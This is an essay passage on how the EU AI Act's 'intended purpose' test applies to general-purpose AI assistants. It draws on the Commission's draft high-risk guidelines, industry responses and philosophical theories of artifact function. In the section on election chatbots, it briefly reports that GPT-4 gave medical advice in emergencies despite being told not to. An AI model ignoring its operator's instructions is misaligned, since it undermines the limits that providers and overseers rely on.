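Medical device law is a good guide to what counts as evidence of a maker's intention. Device regulators face the same problem of classifying a product before anyone has used it, and courts have seen most of the ways a maker can deny an obvious use. The law is much less helpful for products with a very wide range of uses, such as general-purpose AI.

The EU's exemption for general-purpose software makes sense for a word processor in a hospital, because the staff make the medical judgments. But when a nurse asks a chat assistant whether two drugs interact, the assistant supplies the answer. Calling both general-purpose software hides this difference, which Snitem treated as decisive.

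A device also has few enough uses for its maker to test each one. The FDA authorises a device for a specific use, but Weissman and colleagues point out that a language model will answer questions far beyond that use. They suggest that regulators could authorise "generalized" decision support, or approve the company instead of the product. They concede that nobody knows the best way to assess the safety of a system with such broad uses. The problem is larger under the AI Act, because an assistant's possible high-risk uses range from grading essays to assessing asylum claims.

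US law can tolerate a gap between what a manufacturer tested and how doctors use a device off-label because a licensed professional who knows the patient takes responsibility for that use. A deputy head who pastes thirty applications into an AI assistant has no comparable training, and the applicants may never learn that it happened. It would be a mistake to apply to AI the principle that a maker's knowledge of a use does not by itself make that use intended, unless someone comparable to the doctor takes responsibility.

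Medical device law is stricter about products that people use without a trained intermediary. Decision-support software for clinicians can avoid device status if it meets the FDA's criteria. The agency has indicated that similar software for patients and caregivers would count as a medical device and would in most cases need regulation. If the AI Act followed that example, users' lack of expertise would be a reason to hold an AI assistant's maker to more than its own description of the product.

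## When a broad description counts as a high-risk purpose

Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, an assistant that its provider advertises for any task counts as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. If the final guidelines keep this rule, an assistant like the school's is high-risk by default. Its provider must then either meet the requirements for high-risk systems or tell customers, clearly and everywhere, not to rank job applicants with it.

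### The status of the draft

The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on high-risk classification because it wanted to take account of comments from earlier consultations, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May and accepted comments until 23 July. It plans to consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented, before adopting a final version.

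The Commission does not seem to have adopted final guidelines yet, although campaigners expected them by the end of 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, lists the latest official developments, including a meeting of the AI Board and a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, but no final guidelines. The May wording is therefore the best available guide to the Commission's view, and it could still change before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

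### The rule as an argument

The Paragraph 12 rule can be set out as follows:

1. The provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable across many contexts and functions.
2. The materials do not consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses.
3. High-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.
4. A provider that presents a system this way intends it for every foreseeable use that the presentation covers.
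5. Therefore, the system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses, and the system is high-risk.

The European Commission states the first three premises and the conclusion but leaves out the fourth premise. The conclusion does not follow without it, because the first three premises are about advertising, an omission and some software, while the conclusion is about an intention.

It is unclear whether the third premise is necessary. The Commission first states the rule without it, then adds that the result follows "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. On a literal reading, a broad presentation without exclusions could be enough. A company that advertised a weak text generator "for everything" would then have to treat it as a credit-scoring system, even though it could not score credit. Reading the third premise as necessary is more sensible.

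DLA Piper describes the rule as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, which providers can avoid by clearly excluding those uses in all their documents. The Commission's term, "deemed", is slightly stricter, because a company can normally rebut a presumption with other evidence. Under this rule, a provider whose materials never mentioned hiring could not avoid the high-risk classification by proving that nobody at the company had thought about that use.

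### Whether "any task" includes hiring

The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as a use that the provider has specified, including its specific context and conditions. A provider that writes "for any task" has arguably not specified a use. Hermanns and colleagues similarly read the high-risk rules as applying only if the provider designates a high-risk purpose.

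The best reply is that a general claim covers the specific uses it includes. A shop that sells a ladder as safe for any adult cannot later say that it didn't have heavy adults in mind. It would also be strange if a company took on more duties by advertising a product for recruitment than by advertising it for all office work, including recruitment. The Commission asks providers to describe the intended use unambiguously and to list the different contexts if there are several. A provider that ignores this should not benefit from being vague. Similarly, courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it.

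However, this reply only works for universal claims, and a lot of advertising is merely vague. "Get more done" does not mean that a product can do every job, and it would be a stretch to infer that the provider intends the product for assessing asylum applications. The Commission's phrase "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" does not distinguish universal claims from vague ones or specify how broad a presentation has to be. DLA Piper mentions Harvey, a platform for legal work, alongside ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot as an example of a multi-purpose tool. Harvey has many functions but serves mainly one profession, so a regulator could argue either that it is broadly applicable or that it is not.

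### Why a clause in the terms of service is not enough

The Commission does not accept a clause in the terms of service that excludes a high-risk use if the provider elsewhere "effectively provides for or promotes" that use. Most companies would probably prefer to deal with the rule by adding such a clause.

The Commission added contracts, terms of service and usage policies to the documents it would consider. This follows naturally from the definition in Article 3(12), although that definition does not mention terms of service. The addition also helps providers, because the Commission would now take into account an exclusion in a usage policy.

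Customers see the advertising before they buy, and few read the terms. If one sentence in the terms were enough to rule out a high-risk purpose, every provider could include it and keep selling to recruiters. Regulators would then learn very little from the intended purpose about how providers expected people to use their products.

The draft is less clear about a company whose terms forbid ranking applicants and whose website offers help with "any office task" without mentioning recruitment. The website does not specifically promote the forbidden use. But the Commission also wants limits to be described "across all materials", which could mean that the website must repeat the exclusion or only that the materials must not contradict each other. This may well be the most common situation, and paragraph 12 contains no example of it.

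The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, raised this problem in its consultation response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), and asked for clear examples of when limits in contracts and documentation are consistent enough. The request is reasonable, and the Commission could grant it without changing the rule.

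BSA also proposes that a system should not be high-risk if its provider presents it as general-purpose and as "not specifically developed/designed" for particular high-risk uses. This test is much too weak, because such a statement doesn't prohibit customers from using the system to rank job applicants. A company could publish it and still sell to recruitment agencies.

### Applying the rule to marketing and usage policies

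DLA Piper reports that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly market their products for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. If a provider's sales materials name recruitment, the Paragraph 12 rule is hardly needed, because the provider has specified that use under Article 3(12). The rule matters more when a provider describes its product only in broad terms.

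Naming one of these fields does not always make a system high-risk. Human resources includes scheduling interviews and answering new employees' questions about company policy, which the European Commission gives as examples of tasks that are normally not high-risk. Annex III covers legal research only if the system is intended to assist courts, or bodies that settle disputes out of court with legal effect. Helping solicitors find precedents therefore does not make a law firm's research tool high-risk. The tool could become high-risk if its provider also offered it to arbitration bodies, whose awards are generally binding.

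Usage policies need to be read just as closely, because a policy can mention hiring without excluding it. This table uses invented wordings to show how the rule would treat some obvious choices.

| Wording in the usage policy | Does it exclude ranking applicants? |
|---|---|
| "Do not use this product to evaluate job applicants for an employer." | Yes, provided the other materials are consistent with it |
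| "Do not make hiring decisions without human review." | No, because it allows the use on one condition |
| "Customers must comply with all applicable laws." | No, because the law does not generally forbid ranking applicants with AI |
| "This product is not specifically designed for high-risk uses." | No, because customers may still use it that way |

The second wording leaves the assistant in the high-risk tier, even though it may well make the ranking fairer. In the Commission's view, human involvement does not change what a system is for. A policy that explains how to use an assistant for hiring is, if anything, evidence that the provider expects customers to do so. This wording is probably still the most tempting for a provider, because it sounds responsible and customers can carry on as before with a person checking the result.

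### How much a provider would have to exclude

A blanket ban on "recruitment" would exclude more than the Act requires. In the Commission's view, a system that helps applicants tailor their CVs to a vacancy is not high-risk, because the applicant controls it and the employer is not involved. The same applies to a tool that ranks vacancies for a job seeker. An exclusion that covered only employers' evaluation of candidates would still allow both uses.

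But such an exclusion would miss other high-risk uses. Suppose the head of the school asks the assistant to write a job description for a maths teacher. If the head supplies the tasks and qualifications, and the assistant only writes them up, the Commission would exempt this as a narrow procedural task. If the assistant works out the qualifications from a general description of the job, the Commission would treat the use as high-risk, because the stated requirements strongly influence who gets the job and requirements drawn from past hiring can repeat past discrimination.

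People often give an assistant a one-line request and let it fill in the rest. To stay out of the high-risk tier, a provider might therefore have to restrict what most users consider ordinary drafting. The provider would also have to check the rest of Annex III just as carefully, since a single high-risk purpose is enough to put the system in that tier.

If the third premise is a real condition, it shortens this list. Remote biometric identification, for example, involves comparing people's biometric data with a reference database. An ordinary chat assistant has no such database, so its provider would not need to exclude that use. Whether a provider needs to exclude emotion recognition depends on the version of the product. The Commission does not count typed text as biometric data when a system infers emotions from its content, but it does count features of a person's voice. A company that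 adds a voice mode to its assistant might therefore have to exclude emotion recognition.

Paragraph 12 is in the draft's general principles, so it also covers the product-safety route into the high-risk tier. BSA wants the Commission to confirm that a provider can keep a general-purpose system out of that route by stating in the contract or documentation that customers should not rely on the system for safety functions.

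A provider that wants to keep employers as customers could instead exclude hiring from the general assistant and sell a separate recruitment product that meets the high-risk requirements. The exclusion would then be more credible, because customers who want help with hiring could use the recruitment product.

### The objection that the rule tests capability

BSA argues in a separate September paper, *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), that the paragraph 12 rule turns the Act's test of purpose into a test of capability. Because general-purpose systems can serve many purposes, no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. If a system is high-risk unless its provider prevents all such uses, then every general-purpose system is high-risk, and the distinction between the two categories disappears. In its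 July response, BSA made the point more strongly, claiming that paragraph 12 and two related paragraphs "effectively eliminate the GPAI system category".

The Commission clearly does not regard a system's capability for a high-risk use as enough to make it high-risk. Two products built on the same model can be classified differently. An assistant for "any task" would be high-risk, while a program that its maker describes only as a menu translator would not. The Commission also says that a tool for evaluating tenders is not high-risk just because it could theoretically evaluate a self-employed bidder, provided it does not in effect select or reject the person instead of the proposal.

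Also, paragraph 12 only requires providers to describe the limits on a product's use clearly, concretely and coherently, not to prevent anything. Defenders of the rule can reply that providers are able to do this and already do. BSA itself wrote in its July response that providers "frequently rely on contract terms and product documentation" to communicate limits on use. Its members might need to extend these limits to their advertising, which would cost them some sales but is technically easy.

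The category of general-purpose systems would still exist, because an assistant that writes letters, translates, explains tax forms and debugs code serves a variety of purposes even if its provider excludes everything in Annex III.

The objection is partly right. For a capable assistant, the first premise is usually true because of how companies sell such products, and the third is true of most high-risk uses that involve reading and writing. The tier then depends on whether the provider has excluded those uses, not on capability itself. But as models improve, more high-risk uses become feasible, and the provider must exclude more of them to stay out of the high-risk tier.

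BSA's stronger argument is that changes this fundamental should not be made through guidelines. Article 3(12) contains no rule that a use is intended unless the provider excludes it, and legislators could have added one when they amended the Act in 2026. The guidelines are not binding, but a company would take a risk by ignoring them because its supervisory authorities are likely to follow them.

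BSA's proposal that the Commission delete the sentence about feasible and reasonably foreseeable uses could easily backfire. The preceding sentence already states the rule without that condition, so the deletion would leave broad presentation and the lack of exclusions as the only requirements. It would make more sense to keep the second sentence and replace "in particular" with "only".

BSA's other main argument is that the customer should be responsible under Article 25, which covers changes of purpose after release, because providers may not control or even know what their customers do. DLA Piper goes further and writes that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose "in the regulatory sense", which is hard to reconcile with the words "by the provider" in Article 3(12). Lack of control is a good reason not to blame a provider for a use it has clearly excluded, but a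 weak objection to the Paragraph 12 rule, because that rule classifies a system by the provider's own materials, which the provider fully controls.

### Foreseeable uses and foreseeable misuse

The European Commission uses foreseeability in two ways that seem to conflict. In paragraph 10, it notes that reasonably foreseeable misuse lies outside the intended purpose under Article 3(13). Two paragraphs later, it says that a system's purpose includes high-risk uses in particular where they are "reasonably foreseeable". Ranking applicants with a chat assistant is foreseeable, so it might seem to be both inside and outside the assistant's purpose.

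Considering the provider's materials first can reconcile the two paragraphs. A use is intended if the materials cover it and do not exclude it. Any other use is unintended, and it counts as foreseeable misuse if people can be expected to do it anyway. Foreseeability is relevant in both cases but does not determine whether a use is intended. The table applies this test to ranking job applicants.

| What the provider's materials say | Status of ranking applicants |
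|---|---|
| "For any office task", with no exclusions | Intended use, so the system is high-risk |
| "For any office task except evaluating job applicants", in all materials | Foreseeable misuse |
| The same exclusion, but the website praises a customer who shortlists applicants with the product | Intended use, so the system is high-risk |
| "For translating menus", with no exclusions | Outside the purpose, and misuse if it is foreseeable |

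This reading also counts against BSA's interpretation of the rule. If every feasible and foreseeable high-risk use were intended, foreseeable high-risk misuse could not exist, which would contradict Article 3(13). The Commission may have drafted the paragraph carelessly, but it is unlikely to have meant to contradict that article within a few lines of citing it.

A drawback of this reconciliation is that a provider can turn an intended use into misuse by consistently excluding it, even if customers ignore the exclusion. Suppose a company bans the ranking of job applicants in all the materials for its assistant, then learns that thousands of employers use it for that every week. The materials have not changed, so under paragraph 12 a regulator has no obvious reason to reclassify the assistant. The regulator could look for features that "effectively" provide for the use, such as a template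 for comparing CVs. Without such a feature, the rule covers providers whose materials are vague or inconsistent, but not those that carefully exclude a use in writing and then tolerate it.

### Chatbots asked for voting advice

In its draft guidance on elections, the Commission considers what a general-purpose system does as well as what its provider writes. Annex III lists systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. In paragraph 437, the Commission explains that a system must be directed towards electoral influence and "not merely be incidentally capable of it". A general recommender system that shows people political content among other things is therefore not high-risk, even though it may affect their opinions.

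General-purpose AI systems also stay outside this category if they "offer sufficient safeguards" against a use that influences elections. The Commission's example is a chatbot that clearly replies that it cannot give voting advice. A chatbot may also provide neutral facts, such as how to register, when and where to vote, and where to find the parties' official websites.

The Commission does not say outright whether a chatbot without such safeguards is high-risk, but the natural inference is that it may be. *Intentionality Unlocked*, by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a civil society organisation, draws this conclusion. EPD had worried that the Act's focus on intention would leave almost every AI application outside the election category, but found the draft much broader than expected. It welcomes the coverage of general-purpose chatbots but complains that the point is "somewhat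 buried in the drafting". It wants the Commission to say explicitly when such chatbots are high-risk and which safeguards are enough to avoid that classification.

EPD says the necessary safeguard is to stop a chatbot from answering election-related questions. The draft is more permissive, since it lets a chatbot answer factual questions about elections. But EPD is right that the present wording is hard to apply. Suppose a provider advertises its chatbot for any question and does not exclude voting advice. The chatbot seems to be high-risk under paragraph 12, because people will foreseeably ask it how to vote, but not under the first half of paragraph 437, because voting advice is only one of many things it happens to be able to do.

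One way to resolve this is to distinguish entries in Annex III that describe an activity, such as evaluating job applicants, from those that describe an aim, such as influencing an election. An assistant evaluates applicants whenever an employer asks it to, whatever the provider hoped to achieve. But a provider can offer answers to any question without wanting to affect anyone's vote, so a broad description is weaker evidence of a high-risk purpose for elections than for hiring.

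But the Commission does not apply this distinction strictly. It treats voter advice applications as high-risk if they use AI to ask people about their political views and then name the party that matches best, even though their makers might only want to inform voters. A chatbot does much the same when someone describes their views on rent and nuclear power and asks which party is closest. If the dedicated application is high-risk because its recommendations can steer voters, it is difficult to see why a general chatbot that makes the same recommendations should not be high-risk too.

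The safeguards also go further than paragraph 12. A provider satisfies that paragraph by describing limits consistently, but the chatbot in the election example has to decline the request. This requirement is more demanding and better suited to a product that people use without reading its documentation, but it is also harder to verify. GPT-4 gave device-like medical advice in every emergency that Weissman and colleagues tested, even though they had told it not to, so a provider would need to check that its chatbot really refuses. A chatbot might decline to answer "Who should I vote for?" but still compare a user's opinions with each party's programme when asked less directly.

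The Commission does not place a system in the election category if it drafts slogans and other campaign material for a party to review and does not distribute the material itself. A provider could therefore still let campaign staff write with its assistant, while making sure that it does not advise voters.

EPD asks for explicit rules on safeguards only for elections, but the same question arises for hiring. If a chatbot's refusal to give voting advice shows that its provider does not intend that use, a refusal to rank job applicants should count as similar evidence. The Commission could then ask providers to show both that their materials exclude a high-risk use and that the product ordinarily declines it. This rule would cover a provider that bans applicant ranking in all its documents but sells an assistant that ranks applicants on request.

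## Function as what the designer meant and told users

Regulators work out what a provider intends from what it tells customers. Philosophers of technology have a similar problem with simpler objects. They distinguish an object's *function*, which is what it is for, from everything it can do. They agree that the function of a screwdriver is to drive screws, even though it can also open a tin of paint, but they disagree about what gives it that function. Many point to the designer's intentions, and the most detailed theory of this kind also covers what the designer tells users.

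### What a theory of function has to explain

Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, hold any theory of function to four demands, which they first set out in 2003:

- It must separate a thing's lasting *proper functions* from accidental ones. A chair is for sitting on, even though people also stand on chairs to change light bulbs.
- It must allow for malfunction. A broken television is still for showing pictures.
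- It must require some evidence that the thing can do what people say it is for.
- It must cover inventions. The first zip was for joining two edges of cloth before anyone had worn one.

Most of the same requirements apply to the AI Act's notion of intended purpose. The Act distinguishes intended use from misuse, recognizes that a system can serve its purpose badly, and classifies products that nobody has used yet. The demand for evidence is the only requirement with no counterpart in Article 3(12).

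Houkes and Vermaas admit that their choice of demands is to some extent arbitrary. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga drops the demand for evidence and adds an opposing one, that a theory must allow a thing to have a function which nothing of its kind has ever been able to perform. An amulet against the evil eye is for warding off the evil eye, even if the evil eye does not exist. Regulators have good reason to side with Artiga here. Software sold as a way to detect dishonest job applicants from their voices is for assessing applicants even if it does no better than chance, and an honest applicant whom it rejects still loses the job.

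### The maker's intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* describes several theories that start from the maker's intentions. Randall Dipert distinguishes an instrument, such as a stone that someone picks up and hammers with, from a tool, such as a stone that someone has shaped for hammering. For Dipert, an artifact is a tool that its maker also intends people to recognise as a tool, such as a claw hammer. Amie Thomasson holds that something is a spoon only if its maker intended to make a spoon, largely succeeded, and had an idea of spoons that largely matched that of earlier makers. According to another article in the same encyclopedia, Risto Hilpinen holds that an artifact's existence and some of its properties depend on the character its author intends it to have.

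Hilpinen and Thomasson mainly ask what makes something an artifact of a certain kind. Karen Neander gives a simpler account of function itself. On her account, a thing has a function if its designer "believes or hopes" that it will have some effect and selects it for that purpose. This easily covers new inventions and broken devices, because the designer's hope comes before the first use and a breakdown doesn't change it.

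However, Neander also lets users create functions. Someone who bangs in a nail with the heel of a shoe immediately gives the heel that function. By this standard, the deputy head turns the school's assistant into a recruitment tool just by pasting in thirty applications. Every deliberate use involves an intention, so it is hard to separate proper functions from accidental ones under this theory.

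Counting only the maker's intention would restore the distinction, but it works poorly in other cases. Aspirin began as a painkiller, and many people now take a low daily dose to prevent blood clots. If the original maker's intention fixed the function permanently, preventing clots would always be an accidental use. Today's manufacturers intend both uses, so a defender could appeal to their intentions instead. But suppose a doctor recommends a daily tablet whose manufacturer intended it only for headaches. It would be odd to say that this tablet is not for preventing clots while an identical one from another factory is.

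Makers can also be wrong about what they have made. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who tries to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. If intention were enough, the result's function would be space travel. Thomasson avoids this by requiring the intention to be largely successful, but ordinary mistakes are harder to deal with. Artiga mentions electric bug zappers, which are supposed to reduce the number of mosquitoes nearby but may increase it. Most people would still say the device is for reducing mosquitoes.

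A different problem arises when a maker hides its real aim. Suppose a company tells schools that its program gives children reading practice, but really wants to record their voices to train another product. If private intention determines function, the program is for collecting voices, and no teacher could know it. Vermaas and Houkes (2003) offer part of an answer in *Developing Plans of Use*. A designer may build a sophisticated saw to prove her skill and win customers, but the saw is not for proving her skill, because that is not a goal it helps its users achieve. By the same reasoning, the reading program is for reading practice, and its maker is deceiving the schools. This seems right about function, though a regulator would also want to know about the recordings.

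### Use plans and the ICE theory

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, derive the functions of things from what people do with them. Their basic notion is the *use plan*, a series of actions that leads to a goal and involves handling the object. The plan for a hair dryer is to plug it in, switch it on, move it so that the warm air flows over your hair, switch it off and put it away. Designers devise such plans and pass them on through manuals, advertisements, demonstrations and training. A product's shape can also convey part of the plan. For example, a handle shows people where to hold a cup.

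Their *ICE theory* specifies when someone is justified in calling a capacity of a thing its function. The answer is relative to a particular use plan and a particular body of evidence, and three conditions must all hold:

- I (intention): the person believes that the thing has the capacity, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of it.
- C (causal role): the person can justify both beliefs from the evidence.
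- E (evolution): the person has communicated the plan to others and vouched for these beliefs, or has received the plan along with testimony that the designer holds them.

The initials in "ICE theory" stand for intentional, causal-role and evolutionary, three older families of theories. They base a thing's function, respectively, on intentions, on what the thing contributes to a larger system, and on how things of its kind have come to be reproduced. The ICE theory reduces the evolutionary part to the passing of plans from one person to another.

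The theory accounts well for aspirin. Taking a high dose for a headache and taking a low dose every day to prevent clots are different plans with different goals, so the same tablet has a function relative to each plan. The matchstick spacecraft fails condition C because nobody could justify believing it will fly.

De Ridder points out that a new user's evidence may be just testimony or the text on a package, while an engineer will typically need scientific explanations and prototype tests. Users are entitled to take the designer's word only because they can normally assume that designers are competent and truthful. A designer who lies about what a product can do fails condition I, because the designer does not believe the claim. But a customer with no reason for suspicion can still meet all three conditions, and is then justified in ascribing a function that the designer knows to be fictitious.

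De Ridder changes condition I to account for malfunction. Suppose someone removes the microphone from his phone. Once he finds out, he no longer believes that the phone can transmit his voice, so the original condition fails and the phone seems to have lost its function. The revised condition says that the thing has the capacity or should have it.

Preston's *Of marigold beer* (2003) argues that intentionalist theories, including the version Vermaas and Houkes held at the time, do not separate proper functions from accidental ones. Houkes and Vermaas now call a use proper if it follows a plan that has become socially established, typically because acknowledged designers devised and communicated it. This distinguishes proper uses from accidental ones, but only by giving some designers a status that others lack, and their own intentions cannot give them that status.

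### From a paint tin to a pile of applications

Suppose a decorator's plan for opening a paint tin is to push a screwdriver blade under the rim, press down on the handle and work round the lid. The decorator believes that the blade is stiff enough to lift the lid and that the plan works for this reason, which satisfies condition I. Years of opening tins this way satisfy condition C. If the decorator worked out the plan alone and told nobody, condition E fails, and opening tins is just something the screwdriver can do. Once the decorator teaches the plan to an apprentice, condition E holds for both of them, and opening tins is a function of the screwdriver relative to that plan.

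People occasionally open paint tins with a screwdriver, but this is not its proper function. Tool manufacturers communicate a plan for driving screws, and that plan is the established one, so Houkes and Vermaas can say that a screwdriver is not a paint-tin opener. This could change if manufacturers started printing "also opens tins" on the packaging.

The deputy head plans to paste thirty applications into the assistant, describe the post, ask for a ranking and invite the top five for interview. The deputy believes that the assistant can tell stronger applications from weaker ones and that the plan works because of this ability, so condition I holds.

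Condition C is much harder to satisfy here than it was for the screwdriver. Anyone can see whether a paint lid has come off, but a ranking can look equally convincing whether or not it picks out the better teachers, and the deputy will never see how the rejected applicants would have taught. The provider's assurance could count as evidence if it had tested the assistant on hiring, but a provider that excludes hiring gives no such assurance, so the deputy may well lack adequate grounds for the belief. If so, ranking applicants would not be a function of the assistant even relative to the deputy's own plan.

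If the deputy has good evidence, the outcome depends on condition E. The condition holds if the deputy learned the plan from the provider's guide to recruitment, in which case the use is a good candidate for a proper use. It also holds if the deputy devised the prompt and circulated it among the staff, because Vermaas and Houkes count anyone who develops a use plan and communicates it to others as a designer. A deputy who devised the prompt but kept it private would be in the same position as the decorator without an apprentice.

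Vermaas and Houkes also distinguish proper use from rational use. Soothing a baby with the hum of a hair dryer is rational, because it works, but improper. Use can also be proper but not rational, since a designer can recommend a plan that works badly. If a provider advertised its assistant for shortlisting and the assistant ranked applicants poorly, the deputy's use of it would be proper, but the applicants would be no better off.

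### What plan comes with a general assistant

Whether ranking applicants is a proper function thus depends largely on which use plans the provider has communicated. Vermaas and Houkes suspected in 2003 that their analysis might suit software less well than hair dryers, because software designers may concentrate on what a program does and think less about plans for using it. The gap between what the program does and what its designers planned for is unusually wide in a general assistant, because the provider can release it without having thought through most of its uses.

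One possibility is that the provider communicates a single, very general plan, which is to type a request, read the answer, and ask again if necessary. An empty text box with the words "Ask anything" conveys this plan quite well. A pen comes with an equally general plan, and nobody expects its maker to list everything a person might write.

However, the ICE theory identifies a function with the capacity that makes a plan succeed. A pen contributes the same capacity, leaving a line of ink, to a love letter and a tax return. The assistant contributes its command of polite English to the letter about the boiler, but its supposed ability to judge teachers to the shortlist. The two tasks also have different goals, which is enough to make them different plans, as with the two ways of taking aspirin. "Ask anything" is therefore better understood as a first step that many plans share. A provider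 also could not justify believing that this step will lead to whatever goal a user has.

A more natural reading is that the provider communicates many specific plans through its guides, templates, advertisements and sample prompts. A web page that shows a manager how to paste in CVs, set criteria and ask for a shortlist contains a goal and a series of actions, so it communicates a full use plan for recruitment. This reading gives clear answers where such pages exist. It also fits the way people often learn unfamiliar software, by copying an example.

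It is less clear how far each example reaches. Houkes and Vermaas concede that use plans have no exact boundaries, and they cannot say whether a tea bag dipped in a cup is a different artifact from one left to brew in a pot. This vagueness could benefit a provider. Its guide might teach customers to rank five suppliers by price and reliability, using a prompt that works just as well for job applicants if the customer changes two words. The guide's goal is to choose a supplier, so it does not, strictly, communicate a plan for hiring, although any deputy head who reads it will see how to use the prompt for that.

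The assistant's own replies can also suggest uses. If the deputy asks for a summary of thirty applications and the reply ends with an offer to rank them, the provider's product has given the deputy a plan for ranking applicants. It is debatable whether the provider has communicated that plan, since no employee wrote the offer. But it would be strange to count a brochure that few customers read and ignore an offer that customers see just as they are deciding what to do.

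Finally, a general-purpose model may have no use plan until someone other than its provider makes one. Houkes and Vermaas noticed in 2009 that mobile phones were gaining so many features that they seemed to play a role in many definite use plans "or none clearly". On this view, the provider supplies something closer to a material or a component, and the designer is whoever works out how to reach a particular goal with it. AutoRa, the imaginary admissions tool from Hermanns and colleagues, fits this description because the firm that builds it, not the maker of the language model inside it, devises the plan for ranking applicants.

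This is the most accurate of the three answers for a model that other firms build into their products. It is less convincing for a finished assistant with a name, an advertising campaign and a page of suggested prompts, because a provider that teaches customers how to use its product can hardly say that it left the planning to them. It also gives an awkward result when many people arrive at the same use independently. If a thousand deputy heads each devise a prompt for ranking applicants and tell nobody, condition E fails in every case, so ranking applicants is not a function of the assistant, however common it becomes. A theory based on social practice would probably count it as one.

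The reading with many specific plans works best for the school's assistant, but that reading depends on what the provider chooses to publish.

### How the legal definition compares

Article 3(12) is closer to the ICE theory than to a theory of private intention. It relies on instructions and sales materials, which are among the usual ways to communicate a use plan. A good plan would also specify the context and conditions of use. The table shows how the three approaches treat some possible cases.

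| Case | Maker's private intention | ICE theory | Article 3(12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker hopes employers will use the product for hiring but never says so | Hiring is a function | Not a function, because the maker has communicated no plan | Not part of the intended purpose |
| The maker advertises the product for hiring without checking that it works | Hiring is a function | The maker is not justified in calling it one, but a trusting customer may be | Part of the intended purpose |
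| A school devises a tested hiring prompt and shares it with its staff | Not a function | A function relative to the school's plan, but not a proper one | Not part of the provider's intended purpose |
| The maker advertises the product for "any task" and never mentions hiring | Depends on what the maker had in mind | A function only if the slogan counts as a plan for hiring | Disputed; included under the Commission's draft |

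The legal definition has no equivalent of condition C. This makes sense for a law about risk, because otherwise a company could keep a hiring tool out of the high-risk tier by not testing it. The Act requires evidence later, when the provider of a high-risk system must show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose.

The definition is also narrower than the ICE theory about who can give a thing its purpose, since only the provider can. It is broader in that the legal test includes technical documentation, which may not communicate a use plan to customers because they may never see it.

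The last row of the table matters most for general assistants. Under the ICE theory, a designer can keep a product from having a function just by not communicating a plan for it, but under the Paragraph 12 rule, a provider that describes its product broadly must actively exclude high-risk uses. The ICE theory would support the rule only if "ask anything" were a use plan that covered hiring, which is the least convincing of the three answers. A regulator can still defend the rule as a way to make providers communicate clearly, but it is harder to defend as a description of what they have told customers to do.

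Vermaas and Houkes do treat exclusions as important in another way. They distinguish users who misunderstand a designer's plan from users who deliberately ignore it. Clearer communication, such as the words "push" and "pull" on a door, helps the first group. The second group needs a mechanical solution, such as a closer on a fire door they would otherwise leave open. A usage policy works like the words on the door. At best, it will stop a deputy head who did not know that the provider had excluded hiring. Only a product that blocks requests to rank applicants is likely to stop one who knows about the exclusion and ignores it.

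### "Answering questions" and other thin functions

Even if everyone agreed on how to find an assistant's function, the answer might be useless for judging risk. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, suggests that ChatGPT's intended purpose could be answering questions, automating workflows, providing comfort and entertainment on a bad day, or all of these. A regulator who learns that an assistant is for answering questions knows almost nothing about whom it could harm, since it might tell a birdwatcher the name of a finch or tell a nurse how much morphine to give.

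Ferrario separates three kinds of function that such descriptions tend to mix up. A *techno-function* is the core technical operation, which for ChatGPT is generating text from prompts. A *use-function* is a practical task the system lets people do, and a *social function* is a role it comes to play, such as "virtual therapist". The techno-function of an assistant is clear and stable, but Ferrario considers it insufficient for regulation because much of the effect on people comes from the social functions.

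The usual reply to the objection is that a function can be described at several levels of detail. Ferrario notes that a broad specification picks out a wide class of artifacts and a finer one a narrower class. The same event at the school fits all of these descriptions:

1. generating text
2. comparing documents
3. comparing job applications with a job description
4. ranking applicants for a teaching post so that the head can decide whom to interview

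Each description is true, but only those near the end of the list show the risk. On this view, "answering questions" is a correct description that stops before it reaches the risk.

*Technical Functions as Dispositions* explains that engineers also divide an object's overall function into sub-functions that together add up to it. An assistant's sub-functions might be reading the request, working out an answer and putting it into words. These are the same for the finch and the morphine, so dividing the system into smaller operations would not reveal the difference. A regulator needs to know more about the goal, the setting and the people affected, all of which lie outside the software.

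The reply is sound, but it leaves open who chooses the level of description. A provider that wants to avoid the high-risk tier will prefer "comparing documents", while a rejected applicant will prefer the last description on the list. Article 3(12) supports the finer descriptions because it includes the specific context and conditions of use. Annex III fixes the level for the uses it covers. For example, it lists the evaluation of job candidates, so a provider cannot avoid that entry by calling the evaluation a comparison of texts.

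This works when a provider has one product for one job. At the fourth level, a general assistant has more functions than anyone could write down. Ferrario wants providers to document the different kinds of function, list as many non-compliant uses as possible, and test before release how a system behaves in different social roles. But Ferrario concedes that the documentation burden could easily become prohibitive for generative AI.

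The burden would be smaller if the required detail varied with the risk. A provider could describe its assistant as a tool for writing and answering questions, which would be enough to cover a use like birdwatching, and give more detail only where a use comes close to an entry in Annex III. For employment, it would have to say whether the assistant is meant for drafting job advertisements, scheduling interviews, summarising applications or ranking applicants.

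## Function as what people come to do with a thing

Customers can change what they do with a product while the provider's documents stay the same for years. Manufacturers first sold pipe cleaners to smokers, for example, but many people now buy them to make toy animals. Theories based on designers' plans don't account well for such changes, since customers often make them without telling anyone. Other philosophers instead base a thing's function on the reasons people keep making things of that kind, or on what a community accepts as the proper way to use them.

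### Why people keep making a thing

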